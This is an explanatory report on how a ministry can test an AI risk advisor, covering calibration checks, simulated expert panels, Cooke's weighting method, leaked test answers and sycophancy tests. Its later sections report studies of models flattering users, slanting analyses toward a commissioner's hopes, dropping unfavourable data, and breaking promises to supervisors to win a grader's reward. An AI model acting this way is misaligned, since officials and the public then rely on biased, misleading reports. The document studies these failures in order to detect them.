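The ministry can also check the advisor's probabilities without known answers, because the chances of outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility must add up to 100 percent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a test in which models rated their confidence in each of four possible answers to a question. Depending on the method, the ratings added up to between 198 and 315 percent on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, and to between 135 and 243 percent when it appeared as a user's. The ministry can ask, in separate conversations, for the chance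 that the strain dies out, that it persists only inside the plot, and that it persists outside. If the total is 180 percent, none of the three figures deserves much trust. Presenting a draft estimate to the advisor as someone else's also helps.

### A panel of simulated experts

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) directly tested AI advice on risk estimates, using a simulated Delphi panel of five copies of a language model with roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer. Between rounds, another copy acted as mediator and summarised the answers without names. A three-round Delphi study with humans usually takes three to four months. The paper's experiments, run on two leading models of 2025 (GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1), cost about $530 in total.

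Nobody knows the true value of most risks, so Lorenz and Fritz began with numbers that had already been measured. They used published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that show how often various AI agents succeed at hacking. They hid one success rate at a time, showed the panel the other rates and a description of each agent, and averaged the five panelists' estimates of the hidden rate after a single round.

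| Benchmark | Task for the agents | Correlation with true rates | Average error (points) | Error when guessing the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | Find, exploit and patch flaws in 25 real systems | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | Solve 40 hacking-competition tasks | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | Write attacks for 1,507 vulnerabilities | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

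The correlations are very high, from 0.91 to 0.98, but correlation only measures how closely the estimates rise and fall with the true values. A panel whose estimates were all double the true rates would still have a correlation of 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore better evidence, and it was also small, between 1.6 and 4.1 points. On BountyBench and Cybench, even a perfectly calibrated panel could have had an error that large by chance, because each success rate came from only 40 tasks.

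The panelists' ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value in 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz had asked for "plausibility ranges" and warn against reading them as confidence intervals, but a minister who sees "30 percent (25 to 35)" will probably read the range as one.

The task was also easier than most risk assessments. The panel saw how similar agents had done on the same test and could place the hidden agent among them. On CyberGym, the panel's largest calibration error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent it was shown. Assessments of new technologies often have to go beyond the known cases in the same way.

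#### Removing the evidence

An estimate should get worse when the evidence for it disappears. Lorenz and Fritz reran the test with the names and descriptions of the agents, the benchmark or both removed. With both removed, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. A panel that guesses near the average of the visible rates can produce a negative correlation, because when the hidden rate is high, the average excludes it and the guess is slightly low. On BountyBench, the correlation within each type of task fell from 0.71 to 0.30.

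Most of the improvement came from telling the panel the agents' identities, and describing the benchmark alone barely helped. The panel used what it was told about each agent, perhaps together with what it already knew about the models behind them. This reliance on available information helps when a model knows the field, but is a problem when it must assess a strain that nobody has written about.

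The ministry can easily run the same test. It asks the AI system how likely the strain is to persist, first with the full dossier, then without the applicant's survival data, then with the strain's name replaced by a code. If the answer is 0.2 percent all three times, the applicant's data did not affect it, even if the report cites them. If the answer changes, the ministry still has to check whether it changed by the right amount.

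#### Comparing the panel with people

In 2025, Murray and colleagues asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely someone was to develop working malware with the help of language models of varying ability. The two panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel simulated by GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one human panel, and a panel simulated by Claude Opus 4.1 came within 12.8 points of the same one. GPT-5.1's estimates must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from the other human panel's on average, and nobody knows which panel was right. The comparison shows that the simulated estimates fall within the range of human disagreement, which is wide here, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was as good as the experts.

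The models did less well on sea level. Lorenz and Fritz used simulated panels to repeat a 2019 study by Bamber and colleagues, in which 22 ice experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the oceans. Under strong warming, the experts' median estimate for 2050 was 120 millimetres, while both simulated panels gave about 65. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The models' estimates differed from the 2019 study's even though it was old enough to have been in their training data, which might have helped them match it.

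The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 observations from after 2018, and its medians fell by 11 to 28 percent. The AI panel can be rerun in minutes, which is an advantage over calling back 22 experts. However, the new data covered only a few years, and the changes they showed were fractions of a millimetre, smaller than their margins of error. The estimate for 2300 under strong warming still dropped from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The panel responds to new evidence, but this experiment doesn't show whether it responds too much.

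#### The ransom question

Barrett and colleagues asked human experts about the average ransom after a successful attack. Their worksheet listed a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30 percent chance that the victim pays. The human panel started from $550,000, the average among victims who pay. In each simulated panel, four of the five panelists multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks. The question was ambiguous, and both readings are sensible. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that the amount applied only to victims who pay, every panelist's estimate for the weakest AI model was within 6 percent of $550,000.

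Claude Opus 4.1's written reasons did not show the multiplication. Lorenz and Fritz found it in the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, which a commissioner may not see. They might never have looked there without a human panel to compare the model with.

Discussion then made the mistake worse. One Opus panelist had started from the intended figure and estimated $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and mentioned one notably higher estimate. The panelist wrote that its estimate had been an outlier and cut it to $275,000. This left the panel in closer agreement but further from the intended answer.

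In the ransomware study as a whole, different roles played by the same model were 2.4 points apart before discussion and 0.5 points apart after it. The same role played by the two different models was 4.8 points apart before and 4.4 after. Human panels also converge, but less. By the measure Lorenz and Fritz used, the spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55 among the human experts and from 0.49 to 0.19 among the Opus panelists. A commissioner should therefore ask for the first-round answers and a run on a second model, and treat a narrow final spread as almost no evidence of certainty. Different models can share errors, so a small gap between them isn't proof either.

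### Cooke's method

Risk analysts had to decide which experts to believe long before language models existed. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke developed the *classical model*, which scores experts on *seed questions*, questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows, or will soon know, but the experts do not. Engineers and health agencies have used it to assess nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food poisoning.

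For each seed question, the expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, one with a 50 percent chance and one with a 95 percent chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. The organiser counts how many fall into each bin and calculates

D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions, s the share of true values that fell into a bin and p the share that should have. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck. It comes from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

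In an invented example, the ministry asks 20 seed questions, so the expected counts of true values in the four bins are 1, 9, 9 and 1. A human ecologist gets 2, 8, 9 and 1, so D is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. The AI advisor gets 5 in every bin, so D is 20.4 and the score is about 0.00014. Half of the true values fall outside the advisor's 90 percent ranges, and a calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 tests.

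An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores *informativeness*, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight in the final answer depends on the product of the two scores. In the ministry's case, the ecologist would get nearly all the weight.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested the weighting on data from 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using 80 percent of the seed questions and checked them on the rest. Weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke invented the method, so he is not its most neutral judge, but the data are public and the margin is large.

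Human experts need the test as much as AI advisors do. *Expert Elicitation*, which reviews 33 applications of the classical model, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. An AI advisor that fails the test may be no worse than a typical human expert, so the ministry should give both the same questions.

Cooke and colleagues also warn against averaging the ends of experts' ranges, an easy mistake to make with an AI panel. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the ends produces 5 to 6, which looks very precise but which neither expert believes. The organiser should instead average the experts' probability distributions, which gives a range from 0 to 11.

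#### Applying it to an AI advisor

Zheng and Zhang (2026) adapted the idea to groups of language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, using the logarithmic score in place of Cooke's. They set the weights using a fifth of the questions in each subject and tested on the rest. Weighting made little difference with three leading models of similar quality. With seven models of mixed quality, the weighted group got 94.3 percent right on the MMLU exam benchmark, compared with 92.1 percent for a plain average and 93.5 percent for the best single model. It was also confidently wrong half as often as the best single model. On a harder version of the exam, the best single model was slightly more accurate than the weighted group. Both exams are public multiple-choice tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model judges soil.

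The choice of seed questions matters more than the formula. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that the method probably needs more than ten of them, and notes that each one takes up the expert's time. An AI advisor needs almost no time to answer, so the limit is how many unpublished answers the ministry can find. More questions also make the calibration score stricter, because small faults show up more clearly, so if the advisor answers 200 and the ecologist answers 20, their scores are not comparable.

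The questions should not all depend on the same circumstances. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score if one anomaly affects many questions. If the laboratory tested all 20 strains in the same unusually dry summer, an expert who expected normal rain could miss on most of them for that reason alone. Likewise, one lucky guess about the weather could look like 20 successes. The ministry should draw its questions from several sites and years, and start a new conversation for each one so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. It should also fix the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

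### When the model has seen the answers

A model whose training data included the test answers can score well without being able to estimate anything. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this on Cybench, because an early version of it had appeared before either model's training data ended. They asked each model to state the agents' success rates from memory alone. The average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, against 4.5 and 4.9 in the real test, so memory alone can't explain the results. When they included only agents whose results came out after the training data ended, the errors rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points, which could be chance.

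The ministry can run the same check by asking the model for each seed answer without providing the file. If the model can already give it, the question is useless. The ministry can also ask for numbers that nobody has published, as Hobor and colleagues did when they calculated percentages for narrow groups from raw survey data. A model with web search may also find the answer during the test.

A model tested on past events may have already seen the answers. If a researcher asks it to "forecast" last year's election, traces of the result may be in its training data or in search results that seem to come from before the vote. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, cites such leaks as its reason for distrusting many claims that AI has beaten top forecasters. The safest test uses questions whose answers don't exist yet.

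### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

On questions of that kind, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters by late 2026. In a Metaculus tournament reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. That gap could easily be chance (p = 0.935), and it had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points below the professionals, so the choice of bots also matters.

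The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) similarly found that several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

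The objection doesn't apply to live competitions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these agents, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that about half of ForecastBench's question types come from prediction platforms, and that forecasters receive the current market price with those questions. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the market price and none clearly beat it, so copying the price would have been a very good strategy. There is no market on the ministry's bacterium, so the ministry's advisor would have no price to start from.

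### Why this skill may not carry over

Forecasting tournaments use questions that can be settled soon. Metaculus scored the bots in its spring 2026 tournament on 297 questions about events between January and May of that year. Past frequencies and the latest news are a good guide over a few months, but they are less help with the ministry's question, which is about something that has never happened and may take decades to show.

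The ministry is also asking a conditional question, because it wants to know how likely the strain is to persist outside if a trial runs without a buffer strip. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since but were still behind top superforecasters. The ministry's question is harder still, because it is about the effect of the buffer strip. Applicants may offer buffer strips mostly for risky strains, so a forecaster who relies on past cases could associate the strips with more escapes even if the strips help prevent them.

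New technology seems to be hard for everyone to forecast. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, in 2026. AI solved one that year. An advisor with an excellent record of forecasting elections could therefore greatly underestimate what a new technology will do.

Yes-or-no questions can also hide errors in the range of values a model predicts. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the benchmark doesn't ask for ranges or distributions. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave up to 29 models the start of a series with accelerating growth that may then break, such as an epidemic, and asked for a full distribution of later values. On measles outbreaks in American states before the vaccine, more capable models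 forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 16 to 20 weeks ahead. Their upper estimates continued the early growth, but most outbreaks peaked well below those estimates.

When Merrill and colleagues scored comparable forecasts in a strategy game, the more capable models did better on a single yes-or-no threshold but worse on a score that counts errors at every threshold. The problem arises when accelerating growth is followed by a break, since more capable models did better when steady growth was followed by the same kind of break.

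Telling the models what the numbers measured improved their forecasts for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation, then followed the trend anyway and overshot by a factor of about seven million. A bacterium that multiplies until it runs out of food or suitable soil follows a similar curve. The same error would make the advisor exaggerate the bacterium's spread, and the ministry might then refuse a harmless trial. For *long-tailed* risks in general, the ministry should ask for the whole probability distribution and score its upper end separately.

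Even a good near-term record may not show whom to trust about distant risks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and the two groups disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe this century. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their accuracy on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The groups were about equally accurate overall, so three years of results did not settle which was right about the rest of the century.

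### How many quiet trials support 0.2 percent

The applicant might answer that the ministry should forget about forecasters and look at the record. Suppose there have been 60 comparable one-year trials and the strain never persisted outside the plot in any of them (an invented record, as are the other trial numbers below). If the true chance of persistence is p per trial, the chance of 60 clean trials is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

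p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9 percent.

At 95 percent confidence, the 60 clean trials show only that the rate is below about 5 percent, which is 25 times the advisor's figure. A higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in 20. For any number of clean trials, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by that number.

To show in the same way that the rate is below 0.2 percent, the ministry would need about 1,500 trials with no case of persistence, because the number of trials n must satisfy 0.998ⁿ ≤ 0.05. If the true rate were exactly 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one case in 1,500 trials would be 95 percent. A single case would raise the number of trials needed to about 2,400.

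The formula assumes independent trials. If the 60 trials took place at 12 sites, five at each, and all the trials at a site tend to turn out the same way, they provide an amount of evidence closer to that of 12 independent trials than 60. With 12 trials, the limit rises from 5 percent to about 22 percent. Trials should also count as "comparable" only if they involve the same kind of strain, soil and weather, and an applicant has a reason to include trials that don't.

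Splitting the event in two, as the ministry did when it wrote its question, considerably reduces the number of trials needed. The ministry could try to show separately that cells leave the plot in fewer than 2 percent of trials and that, when they do leave, they establish themselves less than 10 percent of the time. Showing each with 97.5 percent confidence, which gives 95 percent for the two together, takes 183 trials in which no cells leave and 36 tests in realistic soil in which none establish themselves. That is still a lot, and the test soil has to be as wet as after heavy rain, but it is more feasible than 1,500 field trials.

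Knowledge of the bacterium's biology can justify a figure far below 5 percent. For example, the bacterium may be unable to live without a nutrient that only the trial wheat supplies. But the figure then depends almost entirely on that knowledge, because 60 clean trials favour 0.2 percent over 2 percent by only about three to one. The report should state what the figure depends on, so that someone can test whether the bacterium dies without the nutrient.

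The advisor's score on the 40 laboratory questions doesn't show whether the 0.2 percent figure is accurate either. The answers to those questions were probabilities of 20 and 90 percent, and an advisor can be well calibrated at those levels but wrong by a factor of ten at 0.2 percent. To test it at that level, the ministry would need well over a thousand questions with equally small probabilities, about sufficiently similar events. Until it has them, it can work out its decision twice, once with 0.2 percent and once with 5 percent. If both figures lead to the same decision, the ministry doesn't need to know which is right.

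## Testing for bias toward the commissioner and toward the AI's developer

The ministry had no preferred answer to any of the 40 laboratory questions, but it does have one to the question about the field trial. Suppose the minister has promised farmers cheaper fertiliser (an invented promise, like all the numbers in this case). A sycophantic advisor may estimate well when nobody prefers a particular answer, yet play down a risk when the request shows which answer is wanted.

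### How training for approval produces sycophancy

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. It usually does so by giving each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

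The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. Whether an answer is true affects its score only to the extent that the people comparing answers noticed and cared. Suppose, as an invented example, that people choose the answer that agrees with the user 60 percent of the time when both answers are equally accurate. The reward model then gives agreement a bonus of about 0.4 points, and an answer that contradicts the user has to be better by that much to get the same score.

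People's real choices do contain such a bonus. Balani and Panda recount in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) that Sharma and colleagues traced part of AI assistants' sycophancy to preference data that rewarded agreement over correctness. Batista and Griffiths list other possible causes in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). A model may treat a request for help as a request for confirmation, or text that fits the user's stated view may be the most likely continuation. If either is right, better raters won't fix the problem, but keeping the minister's hopes out of the prompt might help.

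Developers also train models with automated graders, and a model can learn to seek a good grade instead of trying to do the task well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training. They trained two copies of each version on made-up documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

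These versions had received no safety training, so the numbers don't come from a product the ministry could rent. A grader used in training also differs from a commissioner. But the experiment does show that training can make a model's behavior depend on what it has learned about whoever scores it. An advisor could plausibly treat the ministry's approval the same way, though this is an inference.

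### What agreeable advice does to the people who get it

The best-known experiments concern personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The models also took the poster's side in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. They endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

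Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable or a critical model. Those who used the agreeable model rated themselves as being in the right about 25 percent more strongly and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers more highly, so training on user ratings will tend to reinforce agreeable answers. In another experiment, people rated advice lower when told it came from an AI system, but the advice swayed them just as much.

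Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants judged the agreeable models and the others equally objective, so they apparently couldn't tell which were agreeable. The agreeable answers seldom stated outright that the user was right, and tended to use neutral, academic language. This should worry a ministry, since risk reports use that language throughout.

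These percentages are weak evidence about risk reports. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and the rate varies a lot even within personal advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted in Willison (2026), found sycophancy in 9 percent of such conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Sycophancy might be less of a problem in technical reports, because measurements limit what the advisor can plausibly write, but a 300-page dossier also gives it far more to leave out.

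Batista and Griffiths' paper is about leaving things out, so its argument applies more easily here. They consider a user who states a hypothesis and asks for evidence. An unbiased advisor supplies evidence as it occurs in the world, while a sycophantic one supplies the evidence to be expected if the hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and updates by Bayes' rule as though the evidence were a fair sample.

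In an invented example, the ministry's officials think there is a 60 percent chance that the strain dies out in local soil. If it does die out there, 90 percent of studies of related strains should show the bacteria dying out, and if it doesn't, half of them should. Six in ten officials tell the advisor they expect the strain to die out, and the rest say they expect it to persist. The advisor picks each official's study as if that official's expectation were true, so 74 percent of them receive a study in which the bacteria died. Those officials raise their estimate that the strain will die out to 73 percent. The other 26 percent receive a study in which the bacteria survived, and they lower their estimate to 23 percent. The average is still 60 percent, because the officials' opinions, rather than the soil, determined which studies they saw.

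Individual officials' confidence does change, however. An official who expected the strain to die out and then reads five such studies in a row will be 97 percent sure that it will, whether or not that is true. Checking the citations would not reveal the problem, because all five studies may be real and correctly summarised.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a number puzzle. Their 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and got further examples from GPT-5.1 over three rounds. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is "increases by two".

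| How the AI chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm. A fifth version, which was told to praise participants but given no instructions about the examples, had a discovery rate of 11.8 percent, which suggests that the choice of examples does more harm than the flattery. The puzzle is abstract and had no real stakes, so the size of the effect may differ for a real decision. The ministry should still take the easy precaution of asking for every study that meets criteria set in advance, and never for "evidence that the strain dies out".

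### AI analysts who know which result is wanted

Several experiments from 2026 resemble a risk assessment more closely, because the AI system had data to interpret and a hint about the preferred conclusion.

Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of four made-up studies. One found a real effect, one found an apparent effect that had another cause, one was large and found no effect, and one was too small to show anything either way. They worded the request in four ways, asking for a balanced reading, strict honesty, brutal criticism or the strongest possible case that the findings mattered. They ran each combination of study and wording 30 times, producing 480 reports, and a second model judged whether each report's conclusion was right.

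Most conclusions held up when the request pushed for one side. Reports on the study with the misleading cause were right whatever the request. But reports were usually wrong for two combinations of study and request. When the request demanded brutal criticism, 97 percent of the reports on the real effect wrongly cast doubt on it. When the request demanded the strongest case, all 30 reports on the small study were wrong. Unexpectedly, most of these presented the study as good evidence that there was no effect, rather than inventing one, when the study was too small to tell.

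A finding of "no effect" is disappointing in most research but reassuring in a risk assessment, and a handful of field trials without an escape is too small a study to support it. Balani and Panda do not name the model they tested, and the judge could also make mistakes, so the exact percentages may not hold for another advisor. Still, a commissioner who wants an accurate reading should probably ask for a balanced one, since harsh instructions also distort the assessment.

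A request can bias an AI system's analysis even if it doesn't sound improper. Balani and Panda describe an experiment in which Asher and colleagues asked two coding agents, which write and run their own analysis code, to find significant results in data that contained almost none. The agents refused, calling it misconduct. When the researchers described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents carried it out. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary work, with an agent that helps staff analyse experiments comparing versions of a product. In a number of sessions with people who wanted positive results, the agent recommended dropping the days with unfavourable readings.

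Researchers disagree about whether a stated belief is enough to bias an agent without any such request. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that it is. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real connection.

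The logs show that the two camps got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap opened as each agent looked at its results and decided what to try next, and it widened when each agent picked its final model. Reading the reports would not have revealed this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of them, and most of the human reviewers passed 78 percent of a sample of 40.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied the same immigration question and got a different result. A stated belief changed the methods their agents chose, but not the average estimates or the final verdicts. The two teams used different models. Miao and colleagues also made each agent select one result out of 100, which gives a preference more opportunity to affect the result and may explain part of the disagreement.

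When Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly told the agents to look for support for the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported rose from 10 to 90 percent, while its estimates hardly changed. The agent had left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. An official who compared only the estimates in two such reports would miss the bias, so a test for bias has to record the conclusions as well.

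### When the answer depends on who is named

Risk ratings can also change with the person named in the request. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) asked a model which risks applied to three AI systems from the standpoint of different people. For a system that decides who needs surgery, these people included surgeons, patients and nurses. The model's answers differed between at least two standpoints on 21 percent of the risks for the surgery system, 56 percent for self-driving cars and 66 percent for fraud detection.

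This is weak evidence of flattery. Surgeons and patients face different risks, and the researchers wanted the model to reflect that. Their scoring also makes disagreement easy to find. It counts a conflict if even one of eight or nine people differs from the rest, and it counts a risk for a person only if the risk came up in every paraphrase that produced any risks. Without knowing how often the ratings differ between identical requests, we can't tell how much of the 66 percent is noise.

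AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* examines how the German, Swiss and British governments use chatbots. The organisation, which campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, found little public record of what officials type into them. Germany's digital minister told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day using a chatbot to structure his thoughts, but his ministry said in response to a freedom-of-information request that he had not used one in his role as minister.

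AlgorithmWatch therefore wrote prompts of the kind that officials might use. In one, a policy analyst had to answer two emails about AI regulation, each of which asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to the office of a centre-left politician favoured strong regulation "with Medium confidence". The reply to the office of a centre-right politician favoured caution about regulation, also with medium confidence. Besides the names, the emails differed in the worries they mentioned, which were market concentration in one and compliance costs in the other. The prompt also asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The example shows that a model can fit its reading of the evidence to the reader, but not whether the name or the stated worry was responsible.

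In a cleaner example, AlgorithmWatch changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 when it was attributed to a university economics institute and at 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. Many people would rate it higher coming from the foundation, since an argument that persuades an opponent may be especially good. AlgorithmWatch calls its tests small-scale and reports that similar changes sometimes had no effect, so these examples don't show how common the problem is. They do cast doubt on the common official advice to tell the chatbot whom a briefing is for.

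### Advisers who gain by backing harmful gambles

A human adviser can have a sound selfish reason to support a bad plan. In *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (2026), Axelrod and Page describe an adviser who backs a plan they expect to do more harm than good, even though the leader rewards good advice and punishes bad advice equally. This can happen when most possible outcomes are good but a few are so terrible that the average is negative.

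Take a plan with a 95 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 5 percent chance of losing 40 (invented figures). For the leader, the average result is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 40 = −1.05.

If the adviser earns 1 point when a plan they endorsed turns out well and loses 1 point when it turns out badly, their average is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = +0.90.

The adviser therefore gains by endorsing a plan that harms the leader more than it helps. Talking the leader out of it earns the adviser nothing, because nobody sees a disaster that didn't happen. The incentive would disappear if the adviser lost 40 points for a catastrophe, but few employers can impose a penalty that large.

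The leader will also struggle to spot such an adviser. An adviser who backs plans like this has a 60 percent chance of a clean record after ten plans, while a careful one who backs only plans with a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe has a 99 percent chance. A clean record is therefore less than twice as likely with the careful adviser.

The field trial could be a gamble of this kind. Under the ministry's central estimate, the expected loss is €410,000 and the benefit is €3 million, so approval pays on average. But if one spread in ten damages soils across the region, which is within the ministry's range, the expected loss rises to about €4 million and the trial loses about €1 million on average. Even then, the trial has a 99.8 percent chance of avoiding severe damage, so whoever recommends approval will almost certainly look right.

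Axelrod and Page's model is about people, and extending it to AI is an inference based on a similarity in scoring. Raters score a report for training before the outcome is known, and a bad rating may penalize the AI equally whether the mistake would cost €500 or €2 billion. An AI trained this way could learn to reassure without expecting any harm. The ministry can add to the pressure by repeatedly renewing its contract with whichever advisor's approvals have "worked out" so far.

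The Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026) lists the researchers' remedies. One is to judge advisers by the depth and coherence of their contributions instead of by outcomes. This is less useful with language models, which can write a coherent case for either side. Another is a formal procedure that includes worst-case scenarios, which suits an AI adviser well. The ministry can require every report to give the most likely outcome, the worst credible outcome and its probability, and the average outcome.

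### The swap test

The ministry can measure sycophancy in its own advisor by changing what the request reveals about the commissioner and keeping everything else the same.

1. Fix the dossier, the question, the model version and the settings. Turn off web search, or give every run the same saved results.
2. Write three requests that differ in a single sentence: the ministry hopes to approve the trial, hopes to refuse it, or has not formed a view.
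3. Choose the main comparison and decide how large a shift would matter.
4. Run each request 20 times in random order, with a new conversation each time.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which request produced which report write down the probability, the recommendation and the hazards each report mentions.
6. Work out how much reports from the same request differ from one another, and compare the shift between requests with that variation.

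The table below shows invented results for 60 runs. Because the probabilities are small and vary by multiples, it gives their geometric mean, which is the average on a logarithmic scale.

| The ministry... | Chance of persistence | Reports recommending approval without a buffer strip | Reports mentioning gene transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopes to approve | 0.15% | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| has no view | 0.20% | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
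| hopes to refuse | 0.22% | 4 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Suppose that reports from the same request typically differ from their average by a factor of 1.6. That is a standard deviation of 0.204 in base-10 logarithms, so the standard error of the difference between two groups of 20 reports is 0.204 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.065. The difference between 0.22 and 0.15 percent is 0.166 on the same scale, or about 2.6 standard errors. Run-to-run variation alone would produce a shift that large about once in 70 tests.

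The shift is probably real, but it is small. The ministry already knows that 60 clean trials can't rule out a rate of 5 percent, so it hardly matters whether the report gives 0.15 or 0.22. The recommendations matter more, and an official who checked only the probabilities would have called this advisor almost unbiased. The recommendations moved from 4 in 20 to 14 in 20, a change that chance would produce less than once in 200 tests, and nearly half of the reports for a hopeful ministry left out gene transfer.

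Some differences are legitimate. A ministry that hopes to approve the trial may reasonably get more detail on how to make it safe, but the probability and the list of hazards should stay the same, because the ministry's hopes don't affect how the bacterium behaves.

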